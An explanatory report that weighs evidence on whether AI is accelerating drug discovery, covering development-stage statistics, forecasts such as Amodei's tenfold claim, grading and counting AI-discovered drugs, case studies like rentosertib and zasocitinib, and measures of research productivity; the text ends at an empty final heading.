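# How to Tell Whether AI Is Speeding Up Biomedical Discovery

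## How a medicine is developed and what a real speed-up would mean

Drug development turns knowledge of a disease into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It typically takes more than a decade, and most attempts fail. Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) in nearly every step, including searching the literature, predicting the shapes of proteins, designing molecules and choosing patients for trials. Leaders of AI and drug companies expect it to speed up biomedical progress, some of them greatly. To judge whether this is happening, you need to know the steps, because AI can make one of them ten times faster yet barely change when patients get the drug.

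### From disease biology to launch

Work on a drug starts with the biology of a disease, including which cells go wrong and which molecules cause this. Researchers use genetic or biochemical evidence to identify a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug will act on. They then validate the target by checking that it takes part in the disease and that altering it would help. Next, they test large collections of compounds or search on a computer for hits, which are molecules that bind to the target and change what it does.

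A hit is rarely a usable drug. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes the standard sequence, in which chemists improve hits through rounds of designing, making and testing until they have a molecule that binds its target tightly, doesn't affect other proteins, dissolves, and behaves well enough in the body. A "lead" is a hit good enough to justify the later rounds. The final molecule, which goes into safety studies and human trials, is called the candidate.

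A potential drug goes through preclinical studies in cells and animals, then three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a small number of people. Phase II tests for the first signs of benefit in patients. Phase III tests the benefit in a larger group of patients. The company then submits its results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and launches the drug if the regulator approves it.

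Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, describes her team's work at Harvard and the Broad Institute on a family in which many generations had suffered kidney failure and early death. The cause was a single wrong letter of DNA, which makes a toxic protein. It took more than five years of laboratory work to find out that the protein piles up in cells because a "cargo receptor" holds on to it. This receptor became the drug target. By then AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures, was available, and it helped the team produce a new drug candidate in what Greka calls "an unusually short timeframe". The candidate worked in human cells and in mice and is now on its way to trials. AI shortened the design of the molecule, but it came too late to shorten the five years of work before that, and the human trials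 have yet to take place.

The best-known figures for the whole path come from a model that Paul and colleagues published in 2010, using data from 13 large drug companies and from Eli Lilly's own records. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) gives the model's duration and success rate for each stage. "Passing" here means moving on to the next stage, and the last column comes from multiplying the rates together. The model describes how large companies worked before modern AI, so it is useful as a baseline but a poor guide to any particular drug today. The bottom rows add two recent figures for overall success, from OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) and from Greka.

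| Stage | Duration in months | Chance of passing | Chance of reaching the market from the start of this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 12 | 80% | 4% |
| Hit to lead | 18 | 75% | 5% |
| Lead optimisation | 24 | 85% | 7% |
| Preclinical | 12 | 69% | 8% |
| Phase I | 18 | 54% | 12% |
| Phase II | 30 | 34% | 22% |
| Phase III | 30 | 70% | 64% |
| Submission to launch | 18 | 91% | 91% |
| Recent estimate, Phase I to approval (OpenAI) | | | 7.9% |
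| Recent estimate, Phase I to approval (Greka) | | | 13% |

The durations add up to 162 months, or thirteen and a half years, of which the first five and a half pass before any human takes the drug. Of 100 programmes that start with a target, about four end in a medicine. The model leaves out the time needed to find the target, so the five years that Greka's team spent finding theirs would come before the first row.

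The recent estimates differ by more than half, and much of the difference can come from how researchers count. Wong, Siah and Lo, whose 2019 estimate is 13.8%, credit a drug with passing Phase II if it has a Phase III trial on record but no Phase II trial. More common methods do not, so they find lower rates. Anyone comparing AI drugs with an industry success rate can therefore make them look good or bad by choosing the baseline. The rate has also changed over time, so Greka's claim that it has not changed in decades is too strong. In one large database that Kimmitt and Vieira cite, it fell from 16.4% in the late 1990s to 7.5% for 2008 to 2011, then rose to 11.6% by 2012 to 2014, before AI could have had much to do with it.

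### Why drugs fail

Most drugs that fail in late trials fail because they do not work well enough. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) covers 640 new drugs that entered Phase III or another pivotal trial (one designed to support approval) between 1998 and 2008, with follow-up to the end of 2015. Of these, 344 (54%) failed. The researchers used regulatory filings, press releases and investor calls to attribute 195 of the failures (57%) to lack of efficacy, 59 (17%) to safety and 74 (22%) to commercial or other reasons, such as a bankruptcy. They found no explanation for the other 16 (5%).

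The share of failures attributed to efficacy could be too low. Companies had published trial results for only 6 of the 74 commercial failures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those drugs had also worked poorly in patients. The pattern is similar earlier in development. Kimmitt and Vieira report a count of Phase II failures from 2008 to 2010 that attributes 51% to efficacy and 19% to safety.

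*Sources & Evidence*, from the newsletter Deep Phenotype, gives three reasons why a drug may fail to work. The target may have been wrong, so the drug hit it but the disease continued. The molecule may not have reached the right tissue at a dose patients could tolerate. Or the trial may have enrolled too few people or used the wrong dose. Nobody seems to have good figures for how many failures each cause explains. The newsletter argues that wrong biology is the main cause, but its most direct evidence is AstraZeneca's account of its own pipeline, which it acknowledges is the company's interpretation, not a statistical result.

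Past experience suggests that better molecules alone may not be enough to reduce failures in drug development. In 1991 about 40% of failures came from drugs that the body absorbed badly or cleared too fast. Chemists learned to screen for this early, and Deep Phenotype notes that the share was down to about 10% by 2000. Despite this technical success, failures from lack of efficacy did not become rarer, and overall success rates fell during the same decade. Greka sees a similar problem now because AI already helps a good deal with designing drugs and is beginning to help with running trials, but the bottleneck is finding the right target.

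### The claim and its arithmetic

The most quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", which Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes and answers, he predicted that AI would "compress the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. Fifty years in five is a tenfold rate, and so is a hundred in ten. (Pairing the ends the other way gives anything from fivefold to twentyfold, so "about ten" is the fair reading.)

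Amodei argues that many of the important discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so with enough intelligence they could be pursued in parallel. He estimates a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because some discoveries do depend on others and experiments take time.

The period covered by Amodei's forecast begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which *The Adolescence of Technology* again defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Someone who thinks that no such model exists yet can accept every disappointing number from 2026 and still believe the forecast. The forecast can still be tested, but a fair test requires specifying when that period began.

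Claims about the present are easier to check. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in April 2026 that AI is "beginning to jumpstart" progress in the life sciences. As evidence, it said that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the field, about three quarters of them to find and compare literature. These figures measure use, and they would be just as high if the work led to no new medicines. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) likewise reports partnerships with six organisations and new drug programmes of its own, but the results of these efforts will come later.

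Sceptics usually point to the trials. *MIT Technology Review*, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, objected in December 2026 to Amodei's claim that Alzheimer's disease, heart attacks and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in under ten years: a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, and no algorithm can skip that. Against a promise of cures by a certain date this is a strong objection. Against a tenfold rate it is weaker, because many drugs can go through their seven years at the same time. Once the pipeline has settled down,

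launches per year = candidates entering trials per year × the chance that each one succeeds.

Trial length does not appear on the right-hand side. Shorter trials bring launches sooner, but over the long run they lead to more launches only if the company uses the time saved to start developing more drugs.

A factor of ten probably can't come from shortening the timeline. In the Paul model, a drug takes 108 months to go from candidate to launch. The newsletter Deep Phenotype estimates that for 54 of those months, patients are taking the drug while doctors wait to see what happens. It assumes that AI can remove 40 to 60% of the administrative work around trials and 10 to 25% of the preclinical work, but none of that wait or the regulator's review. The total saving is 11 to 17%, which makes the path at most 1.2 times as fast. These are the newsletter's own assumptions, and a biomarker that showed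 benefit earlier would shorten the wait, but the assumptions would have to be wildly wrong for time savings alone to give a factor of ten.

Better odds of success could help far more. If every drug that entered Phase I reached the market, instead of the model's 12%, there would be about eight and a half times as many launches with no extra trials. The other way to get more launches is to put ten times as many candidates into trials, which would take roughly ten times as many patients and, unless trials became cheaper, ten times the money. Producing new medicines at ten times the rate needs some mixture of more candidates and much better ones. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, hopes for a more modest gain from better candidates. According to Newsroom America, the company aims to double the number of promising drugs that it can successfully test in late-stage studies.

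### Four things that "faster" can mean

People who say that AI is making drug discovery faster may mean more results per year, less time per result, lower cost per result, or better results (candidates that are more likely to work, or medicines that help patients more). Any one of these can improve while the others stay the same or get worse.

The table's baseline is an invented company that puts 20 candidates into trials each year, 10% of which reach the market. Discovery takes five years, and trials and review take another eight. Finding a candidate costs $20 million, and testing one costs $100 million on average. Each of the other rows changes one thing about how the company works.

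| | Candidates into trials per year | Share reaching the market | Launches per year | Years per drug | Cost per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 10% | 2 | 13 | $1.2 billion |
| AI halves discovery time | 20 | 10% | 2 | 10.5 | $1.2 billion |
| AI finds twice as many candidates at half the price, but weaker ones | 40 | 6% | 2.4 | 13 | $1.8 billion |
| AI picks better targets | 20 | 15% | 3 | 13 | $0.8 billion |

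In the second row, the only change is that each drug arrives two and a half years sooner. Launches run at four a year for two and a half years, while the quicker programmes catch up with the slower ones already under way, and then drop back to two a year. Anyone who counted launches only during that period would see output double and might well mistakenly expect it to keep rising.

The third row would look best in a press release because the company has twice as many candidates, finds each one for half the cost, and launches a few more drugs. But it pays for 40 sets of trials to get those drugs, and each new medicine costs 50% more than before. In the last row, no step is faster and the company makes no more molecules, but the outcome is the best of the three on both launches and cost if the average cost of testing a candidate stays the same.

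No column records how much the medicines help patients. Two launches a year could be two more drugs for a condition that doctors already treat well, or the first drug for each of two diseases. Deep Phenotype cites a catalogue of 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug.

### Leading and lagging measures

Examples of AI speeding up single tasks are already easy to find. Udinmwen (2026) reported one in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*. An 89% cut makes the task about nine times as fast, close to the tenfold rate in Amodei's forecast. But if the task used to take one of the 162 months in the Paul model, the drug would reach patients 27 days earlier, a saving of about half a per cent.

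A number like this is an extreme case of a leading measure, which moves early but is only weakly related to patient benefit. The relationship is weak because a laboratory result is a prediction about patients, and it is often wrong. Lagging measures move later and track patient benefit closely. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues treat drug discovery as a series of decisions about which targets and compounds will lead to a useful drug. How good those decisions are depends on predictive validity, which is how well results in a laboratory or animal model match what happens in people. They point out that predictive validity is very hard to measure before projects succeed or fail, so a team that doubles its speed while using a misleading model can look twice as productive for years.

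Six measures cover the path from one end to the other. A speed-up that began in the laboratory would reach them in roughly this order:

1. Output per researcher, such as papers or completed experiments. A new tool can change it within months, whether or not the results are right.
2. New drug targets. These matter more, given why drugs fail, but most of them have yet to face a test in patients.
3. Development time. The early stages can shorten within a few years. The full time from target to launch only becomes known when a drug gets there.
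4. Success rates in trials. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug works, and so of whether the earlier gains were real.
5. New approvals. On the Paul model's durations, a target chosen at the end of 2026 would become a medicine in the middle of 2040.
6. Cost per new drug. It has to wait for the approvals, since it divides research spending by their number, and any gain would have to show against Eroom's law, the long decline in the number of new drugs per dollar of research.

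The order in which the measures change depends on which stage AI helps with. If AI only found patients for trials more quickly, the effect would appear first in development time, and the first two measures would not change.

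## Which drugs count as AI drugs, and how the leading ones have fared

To judge AI by most of these measures, you have to compare AI drugs with other drugs, but there is no agreed definition of an AI drug. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, an anonymous website that tracks approvals, counts one AI drug that had reached Phase III by November 2026. Singh, in *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker*, gives about 15 for the start of that year. The website counts a drug only if AI chose or designed both the target and the molecule. Singh's figure covers any "AI-discovered" programme, though it is unclear what that term includes.

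The FDA does not classify drugs by whether AI helped to find them, and ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, has no tag for such drugs, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out. (IntuitionLabs is a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies.) Prof Deane, an academic quoted in Human Progress' *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases*, says people have still done a lot of the work in every example so far.

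### A rule for grading them

A workable rule asks what AI contributed to each drug and sorts the answers into five grades:

1. AI chose the target and designed the molecule.
2. AI chose the target, and chemists found the molecule in the usual ways.
3. AI designed the molecule, for a target that scientists already knew.
4. AI matched an existing drug to a new disease.
5. AI only assisted, for example by helping to rank compounds.

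"Chose the target" means software trained on data proposed a protein that nobody was yet pursuing for that disease. "Designed the molecule" means such software proposed the structure that went into trials, or the changes that distinguish it from earlier molecules. If the public evidence is unclear, the drug gets the weaker grade.

That last condition is there because most of the evidence comes from companies that benefit from the AI label. IntuitionLabs accepts a company's claim if it appears in a press release, a regulatory filing or a peer-reviewed paper. IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, is stricter and includes only programmes in which it has verified the use of AI. This leaves a fairly small group of programmes, which most often use AI to design the molecule.

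The table applies the five grades to nine well-known drugs. Most of the dates come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November 2026.

| Drug and developer | Disease | What AI did | Status in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Lung scarring | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase III | Main results, October 2029 |
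| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Chose the target | Stopped after Phase Ib | None |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Designed the molecule | Phase III | Main results, late 2028 to early 2029 |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Stopped after Phase I | None |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing drug | Stopped after Phase II | None |
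| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Inherited bowel polyps | Matched an existing drug | Phase Ib/II | Trial ends in 2027 |
| Baricitinib (BenevolentAI and Eli Lilly) | COVID-19 | Matched an existing drug | Approved | None |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus and Takeda) | Psoriasis | Assisted | Under FDA review | Decision, early 2027 |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Cancer | Assisted | Stopped in Phase I | None |

Some of these grades are open to argument. GB-0895 is one of them, because Generate describes the antibody as "optimized using AI", and a stricter judge could call that assistance. But the count moves a great deal even if you accept every grade:

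| What counts as an AI drug | Drugs that count | Stopped | Furthest any of them has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose the target and designed the molecule | 1 | 0 | Phase III |
| AI chose the target | 2 | 1 | Phase III |
| AI designed the molecule | 3 | 1 | Phase III |
| AI did at least one of these | 4 | 2 | Phase III |
| The same, plus drugs that AI assisted | 6 | 3 | FDA review |
| Any use of AI, including matching | 9 | 4 | Approved |

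The "stopped" column can't be used to estimate a success rate, since these drugs were chosen because people write about them. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 could just as well have been on the list. In a 28-day Phase IIa trial with 91 adults, it proved safe but, according to IntuitionLabs, missed its targets for both itch and inflammation. Adding it would bring the number of stopped drugs to five out of ten.

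Baricitinib, in the bottom row of the table, was an arthritis drug before BenevolentAI's software identified it as a treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved it for that use in 2022. This contradicts the statement in nearly every tracker that no AI drug has won approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2025) lists baricitinib among AI's notable achievements, but the trackers omit it because nobody used AI to discover the drug itself. That is a reasonable rule, but it would also exclude REC-994 and REC-4881, two Recursion drugs that lists of AI drugs usually include.

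### How many are in trials

The best-documented early count comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), a study by researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). They examined the pipelines of "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning firms built around AI, and found that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials between 2015 and 2023. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, a summary of the study, they sorted the molecules by AI's main contribution, which could be a target, a small molecule, a biologic such as an antibody, a vaccine, or a match between an existing drug and a new use. The 75 therefore include matched drugs, but not drugs that large companies designed with AI in their own laboratories.

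The number is much smaller if only molecules discovered by AI count. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that the same study counted 67 such molecules among the 6,147 drugs then in clinical development, or about 1%. Only 24 drugs had a target that AI had discovered. This last count matters more if Greka is right that the bottleneck is finding the right target.

A later count, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* gives the count's cut-off as July 2025. Sixty of the drugs had completed Phase I, and only eight had completed Phase II.

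The most commonly repeated figure in 2026 is higher still, at "over 173" programmes in clinical development. Its source is hard to trace. Live in the Future's *173 AI-Designed Drugs Are Now in Human Trials* credits another blog, humAI.blog; Hamza's *AI Drug Discovery in 2026* credits "Healthcare Discovery"; and IntuitionLabs credits Medspark, an industry tracker. Singh and Hamza both break the total down into about 94 programmes in Phase I, 56 in Phase II and 15 in Phase III, which adds up to 165. None of the four lists the drugs, so readers can't check the entries or tell how the original counter decided which to include.

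*From Lab to Clinic* (Dermawan and Alotaiq, 2025) reviewed 173 studies of AI in drug development, 68 of them on preclinical work. The match with the count of 173 drugs may well be a coincidence rather than the result of someone mistaking studies for drugs, because the review has 40 studies in Phase I, while the drug count has 94 drugs in that phase.

The figure of 15 programmes in Phase III also seems inconsistent with the oncology society's count, in which only eight drugs had completed Phase II by July 2025, half a year earlier. Several drugs may have skipped a phase, but it seems more likely that the two counts used different rules.

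This matters most when someone turns the counts into a growth rate. Medspark, as quoted by IntuitionLabs, reported that the number of programmes had "surged" to 173 from roughly two dozen in late 2023, a sevenfold rise in a little over two years. The starting figure may go back to an estimate like the one in Genetic Literacy Project's *AI drug development opens up the possibility of faster, cheaper pharmaceutical production* (2023), which put "around two dozen" AI-assisted drugs in or entering trials. But BCG's researchers, who went through the pipelines, had found 75 by then. Going from 75 to 173 is a 2.3-fold rise, and going from 75 to the oncology society's 117 is about a 1.6-fold rise. Even the 1.6-fold figure comes from comparing AI-native companies' molecules with a broader "AI-enabled" group. The number of AI drugs in trials has very probably grown, but much of the reported surge could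 come from using different definitions for the earlier and later counts.

### What patents add

Patents offer a check that depends less on publicity, because a company has to disclose a molecule's structure to protect it. In *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, the legal scholars Janet Freilich and Arti Rai test whether AI finds unusually new drugs, as AI companies often claim. They extract the molecular structures from the patents and assess how novel each one is.

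In 2025 Freilich and Rai published an analysis in *Science* of granted patents from more than 100 AI-drug companies. According to *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, they concluded that these companies patent molecules too early and that the industry may abandon useful ones as a result. The worry makes sense in outline. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and once a structure is public nobody else can claim it as new. If a company files early and then loses interest, other companies have less reason to pay for the trials. Freilich and Rai suggested making patents harder to get. IPKat objects that they misunderstand how drug patents work.

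Freilich and Rai's next paper, *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs* (2026), is more favourable to AI. They conclude that the patents "show evidence of scientific progress while revealing new legal challenges". This is some evidence that AI companies are producing real chemistry, but only weak evidence that AI is speeding up medicine, because a company can get a patent long before it knows whether the molecule works in people. If AI companies do file earlier than others, as the 2025 study argued, patent dates will also make their research look faster than it was.

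BCG's researchers also compared chemical structures in an earlier paper, *AI Drug Discovery*. They report no striking difference between AI-derived drugs that block the protein TYK2 and conventional drugs against related proteins, although the AI-derived drugs did spread into less explored areas of chemistry. Two AI-derived drugs that act on serotonin receptors were chemically comparable to conventional drugs.

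### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the strongest case for AI because AI had a part in both of the main discoveries behind it. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live only two to four years after diagnosis, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, used its PandaOmics software to search biological data, papers and grant records for a drug target. The top result was TNIK, a protein that researchers had already studied in cancer. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, they had never linked it to fibrosis. A second program, Chemistry42, generated the molecule. Niazi describes the drug as the product of both generative AI and traditional medicinal chemistry.

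According to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the Phase IIa trial on Springer Nature Communities, doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo (17 patients) or one of three dosing schedules (18 each). Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting which treatment. After 12 weeks, the researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

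Patients on the top dose, 60 mg once a day, gained 98.4 mL on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL. Patients on placebo lost 20.3 mL, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 mL to a gain of 75.6 mL. Existing drugs only slow the decline, so an average gain is encouraging. (Live in the Future gives the placebo loss as 62.3 mL, which makes the benefit look a third larger than in the published results.)

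What matters is the difference between the groups, 118.7 mL, and the two intervals allow a rough estimate of how uncertain it is. They extend 87.5 mL and 95.9 mL on either side of their averages. For independent groups, these combine as

√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL.

The difference therefore lies somewhere between a loss of about 11 mL and a gain of about 249 mL. This range ignores any statistical adjustments, so it can't replace a proper analysis, but it shows that the trial's results are consistent with a large benefit and, just barely, with no benefit.

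Measurement errors in just a couple of patients could change the result. Two patients' lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment, so their true baselines are uncertain. One of them was in the placebo group. An error of 600 mL in one patient would shift the average of a group of 17 by 35 mL, nearly a third of the apparent benefit. Insilico rightly also reported an analysis without these two patients, but only a bigger trial can properly address the problem.

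The first patient in that Phase III trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. Insilico plans to enrol about 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with placebo over 52 weeks. Both figures, for patients and for weeks, are more than four times those of Phase IIa. The registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. Four years looks more realistic, because three would end in September 2029, a month before the main results are due. A separate Phase IIa trial in the United States was still enrolling patients when Insilico published the Chinese results in 2025.

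### Zasocitinib and GB-0895

Zasocitinib is closer to approval than any other drug that trackers call AI-discovered, and it has by far the best results. It is a pill for psoriasis that blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. In two Phase III trials that AIAIAI.FYI summarises, 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or nearly clear skin by week 16, compared with 11 to 13% of those on placebo. Takeda also compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target, in a trial that IntuitionLabs describes. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, over two and a half times the rate on deucravacitinib. The FDA accepted Takeda's application for priority review in September 2026 and expects to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

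The drug clearly works, but it is less clear whether it counts as an AI drug. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger started working on TYK2 in about 2016. Their main tool was free energy perturbation, which uses physics to calculate how a change to a molecule will affect how tightly it binds to the target. Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. It did not need AI to find the target, because Bristol Myers Squibb was already working on TYK2 and won approval for its TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, in 2022.

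News outlets called zasocitinib an "AI-designed pill", and BCG's researchers had classed drugs of this kind as AI-derived. But when Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research and development, was asked about the term "first AI-approved drug", he said it is "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. His reluctance should carry some weight because Nimbus would gain from the label. This report therefore grades zasocitinib only as "assisted", although someone who counts physics simulation as AI would grade it higher.

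GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma that blocks TSLP, a protein involved in airway inflammation. Generate used AI to make it bind very tightly and last longer in the body. In a Phase I study with 96 patients, it had a half-life of about 89 days, so patients should need only one injection every six months. The company's chief executive calls it potentially "best-in-class", meaning better than other drugs with the same mechanism. AI contributed a more convenient and perhaps better molecule, but no new idea about what causes asthma.

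Generate is running two Phase III trials, SOLAIRIA-1 and SOLAIRIA-2, each with a planned 786 patients. The first started in December 2025, and the company expects to finish enrolment more than two years later, in the first half of 2028. The registry lists the main results for late 2028 to early 2029. On this schedule, finding patients will take longer than the treatment and follow-up that come after.

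### The drugs that stopped

DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, was also one of the first to be dropped. Exscientia, a British company, designed it with Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The partners announced in January 2020 that it had entered Phase I in Japan, and they stressed how little time discovery had taken. By 2022 they had stopped developing it. Niazi notes that they did so despite a favourable safety record but doesn't explain why, and IntuitionLabs describes the drug as "quietly abandoned". Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether the drug disappointed or the companies just had better uses for the money.

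Recursion uses deep learning to spot changes in images of cells, which Dermawan and Alotaiq describe as a quick way to find new uses for existing molecules. The company tested one drug, REC-994, against cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In the Phase II trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion nevertheless dropped REC-994 and two other drugs in May 2025. The company said it was streamlining its pipeline, but Bilodeau attributes the decision to disappointing results. Failures like this are hard to classify because weak results and a tight budget often go together. Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues had the same trouble with late-stage drugs that companies dropped for "commercial" reasons.

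Recursion's REC-4881 has done better so far. Recursion licensed the drug from Takeda after Recursion's AI suggested that the drug's mechanism might help people with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of precancerous polyps in the bowel. After about three months of treatment, the median reduction in polyps was 43%. In most patients, the reduction lasted at least 12 weeks after they stopped taking the drug.

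Verge Genomics' VRG50635 is the clearest warning about targets chosen by AI. Verge used its CONVERGE platform to choose a target for treating ALS, which destroys the nerves that control movement. In a Phase Ib trial, the drug missed its main measure of efficacy. Blood levels of neurofilament light chain, a protein that damaged nerves release, rose, although the company had expected them to fall. Verge has since shifted from developing its own drugs to offering its platform to partners. One failure doesn't show that AI picks bad targets, since most targets that people pick for ALS also fail, but better target selection should prevent failures like this.

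Schrödinger stopped developing the cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025, after doctors linked it to two deaths in a Phase I trial that was testing gradually higher doses. The drug blocks CDC7, a protein that cells use to copy their DNA. Schrödinger's platform is mainly physics-based, like the one behind zasocitinib, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure.

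### What a first approval would show

Axios has run conflicting headlines in 2026, with *How AI is supercharging drug development* (Axios, 2026) in July and *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) in September. Despite its title, the July article reported that AI had not yet discovered a drug with FDA approval, and that sceptics thought the failure rate could stay at around 90%. If the FDA approves zasocitinib early in 2027, many outlets will announce the first AI drug. Hamza and the blog Live in the Future both cite analysts who put the chance of a first approval at about 60%, but Hamza gives the deadline as early 2027 and Live in the Future gives it as the end of 2027.

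Which drug counts as the first approved AI drug depends on what AI must have contributed. Zasocitinib would be the first if it is enough for AI to have helped develop the drug, but baricitinib qualified years earlier if matching an existing drug to a new disease counts. If AI must have found both the target and the molecule, the first approval won't come until at least 2029, when rentosertib's results are due.

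More importantly, someone would probably get an approval even if AI made no difference at all. Take the 75 molecules that BCG's researchers counted and give each one the ordinary 7.9% chance of getting from Phase I to approval that OpenAI cites. On average about six would succeed. The chance that none would is 0.921 multiplied by itself 75 times, or about 0.2%. Even the 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets would have an 86% chance of producing at least one approval. Live in the Future does a similar sum and concludes that the question is now how many AI drugs will win approval, and how fast. But if approvals are nearly certain without any benefit from AI, the first one can't be much evidence of a benefit. (The blog rightly adds that drugs from the same platforms may fail together, which makes the true odds less certain than these.)

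An approval is also weak evidence that AI saved time. In a forecast for 2026, Singh argues that AI shortens early discovery but not trials or regulatory review, and that human involvement makes it hard to tell what AI did.

Zasocitinib's timeline is weak evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery. Nimbus and Schrödinger began in about 2016 and had the compound in 2020. The stage in which they used their software therefore took roughly four years, compared with four and a half in the pre-AI Paul model. If the FDA approves the drug in early 2027, the remaining steps will have taken about seven years instead of the model's nine, so most of the time saved will have come after they had designed the molecule.

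## Measuring output per researcher

You can't judge from one drug's timeline whether scientists in general are getting more done. Output per researcher, the first of the six measures, covers all of them. The usual formula comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020):

research productivity = research output ÷ effective researchers.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" in a field by dividing its research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If a field spends $200 million and that wage is $100,000, it has 2,000 effective researchers, however many people it employs. This matters for AI because spending on computing and software counts as research effort, so a laboratory that doubles its output by doubling its spending has not become more productive.

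Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. Continuing to double the density of computer chips, for example, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If productivity in biomedicine has been falling at a similar rate, AI could help a good deal and productivity might still only hold steady.

### Years of life saved

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure output in years of life saved. For each disease, they multiply three numbers: the share of deaths it causes, the average years of life lost by a person who dies of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths, people who die of it lose ten years on average, and its death rate falls by 5%, then the years of life saved are 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 per person, or 100 per 1,000 people. They find about the same figure for all cancers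 at the peak, around 1990.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on each disease by counting papers in PubMed, the US index of medical literature, because spending data for each disease was hard to get. One version of the measure counts every paper on the disease, and the other counts only those labelled as clinical trials.

| Disease and period | Growth in papers | Fall in years saved per paper | Growth in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
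|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

For cancer as a whole, productivity either hardly fell or fell almost fivefold, depending on which measure of research effort you divide by. For heart disease, productivity fell by nearly the same factor as effort grew, so the years of life saved barely changed, and the fall in productivity depends entirely on whether effort really grew that much.

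*Medical Research as a Productivity Indicator* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024) finds no support for a decline in productivity since 2010. Durvasula and colleagues trained a language model to pick out genuine trial reports in PubMed. It found about 150,000 from 2010 to 2022, with practically no change in the number per year. Bloom and colleagues had seen growth in this period because their keyword searches also caught reviews and other papers that only discuss trials. The number of medical papers other than trial reports nearly doubled. Researchers in China wrote much of the increase, reviews multiplied, and average quality fell on several measures. But the cancer figures in the table stop in 2006, so the earlier decline could still be real.

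The dispute is a good reason not to trust paper counts as a measure of either output or effort. If AI doubled the number of cancer papers and changed nothing else, measured productivity would double for anyone who counts papers as output and halve for anyone who counts them as effort, as Bloom and colleagues do.

Years of life saved is a better measure of output than papers, but it changes far too slowly to show an effect of AI by 2026. It can also overstate progress. The cancer version relies on the share of patients who survive five years after diagnosis, which rises when doctors find tumours earlier, even if the patients die no later than they would have otherwise.

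### What else to count

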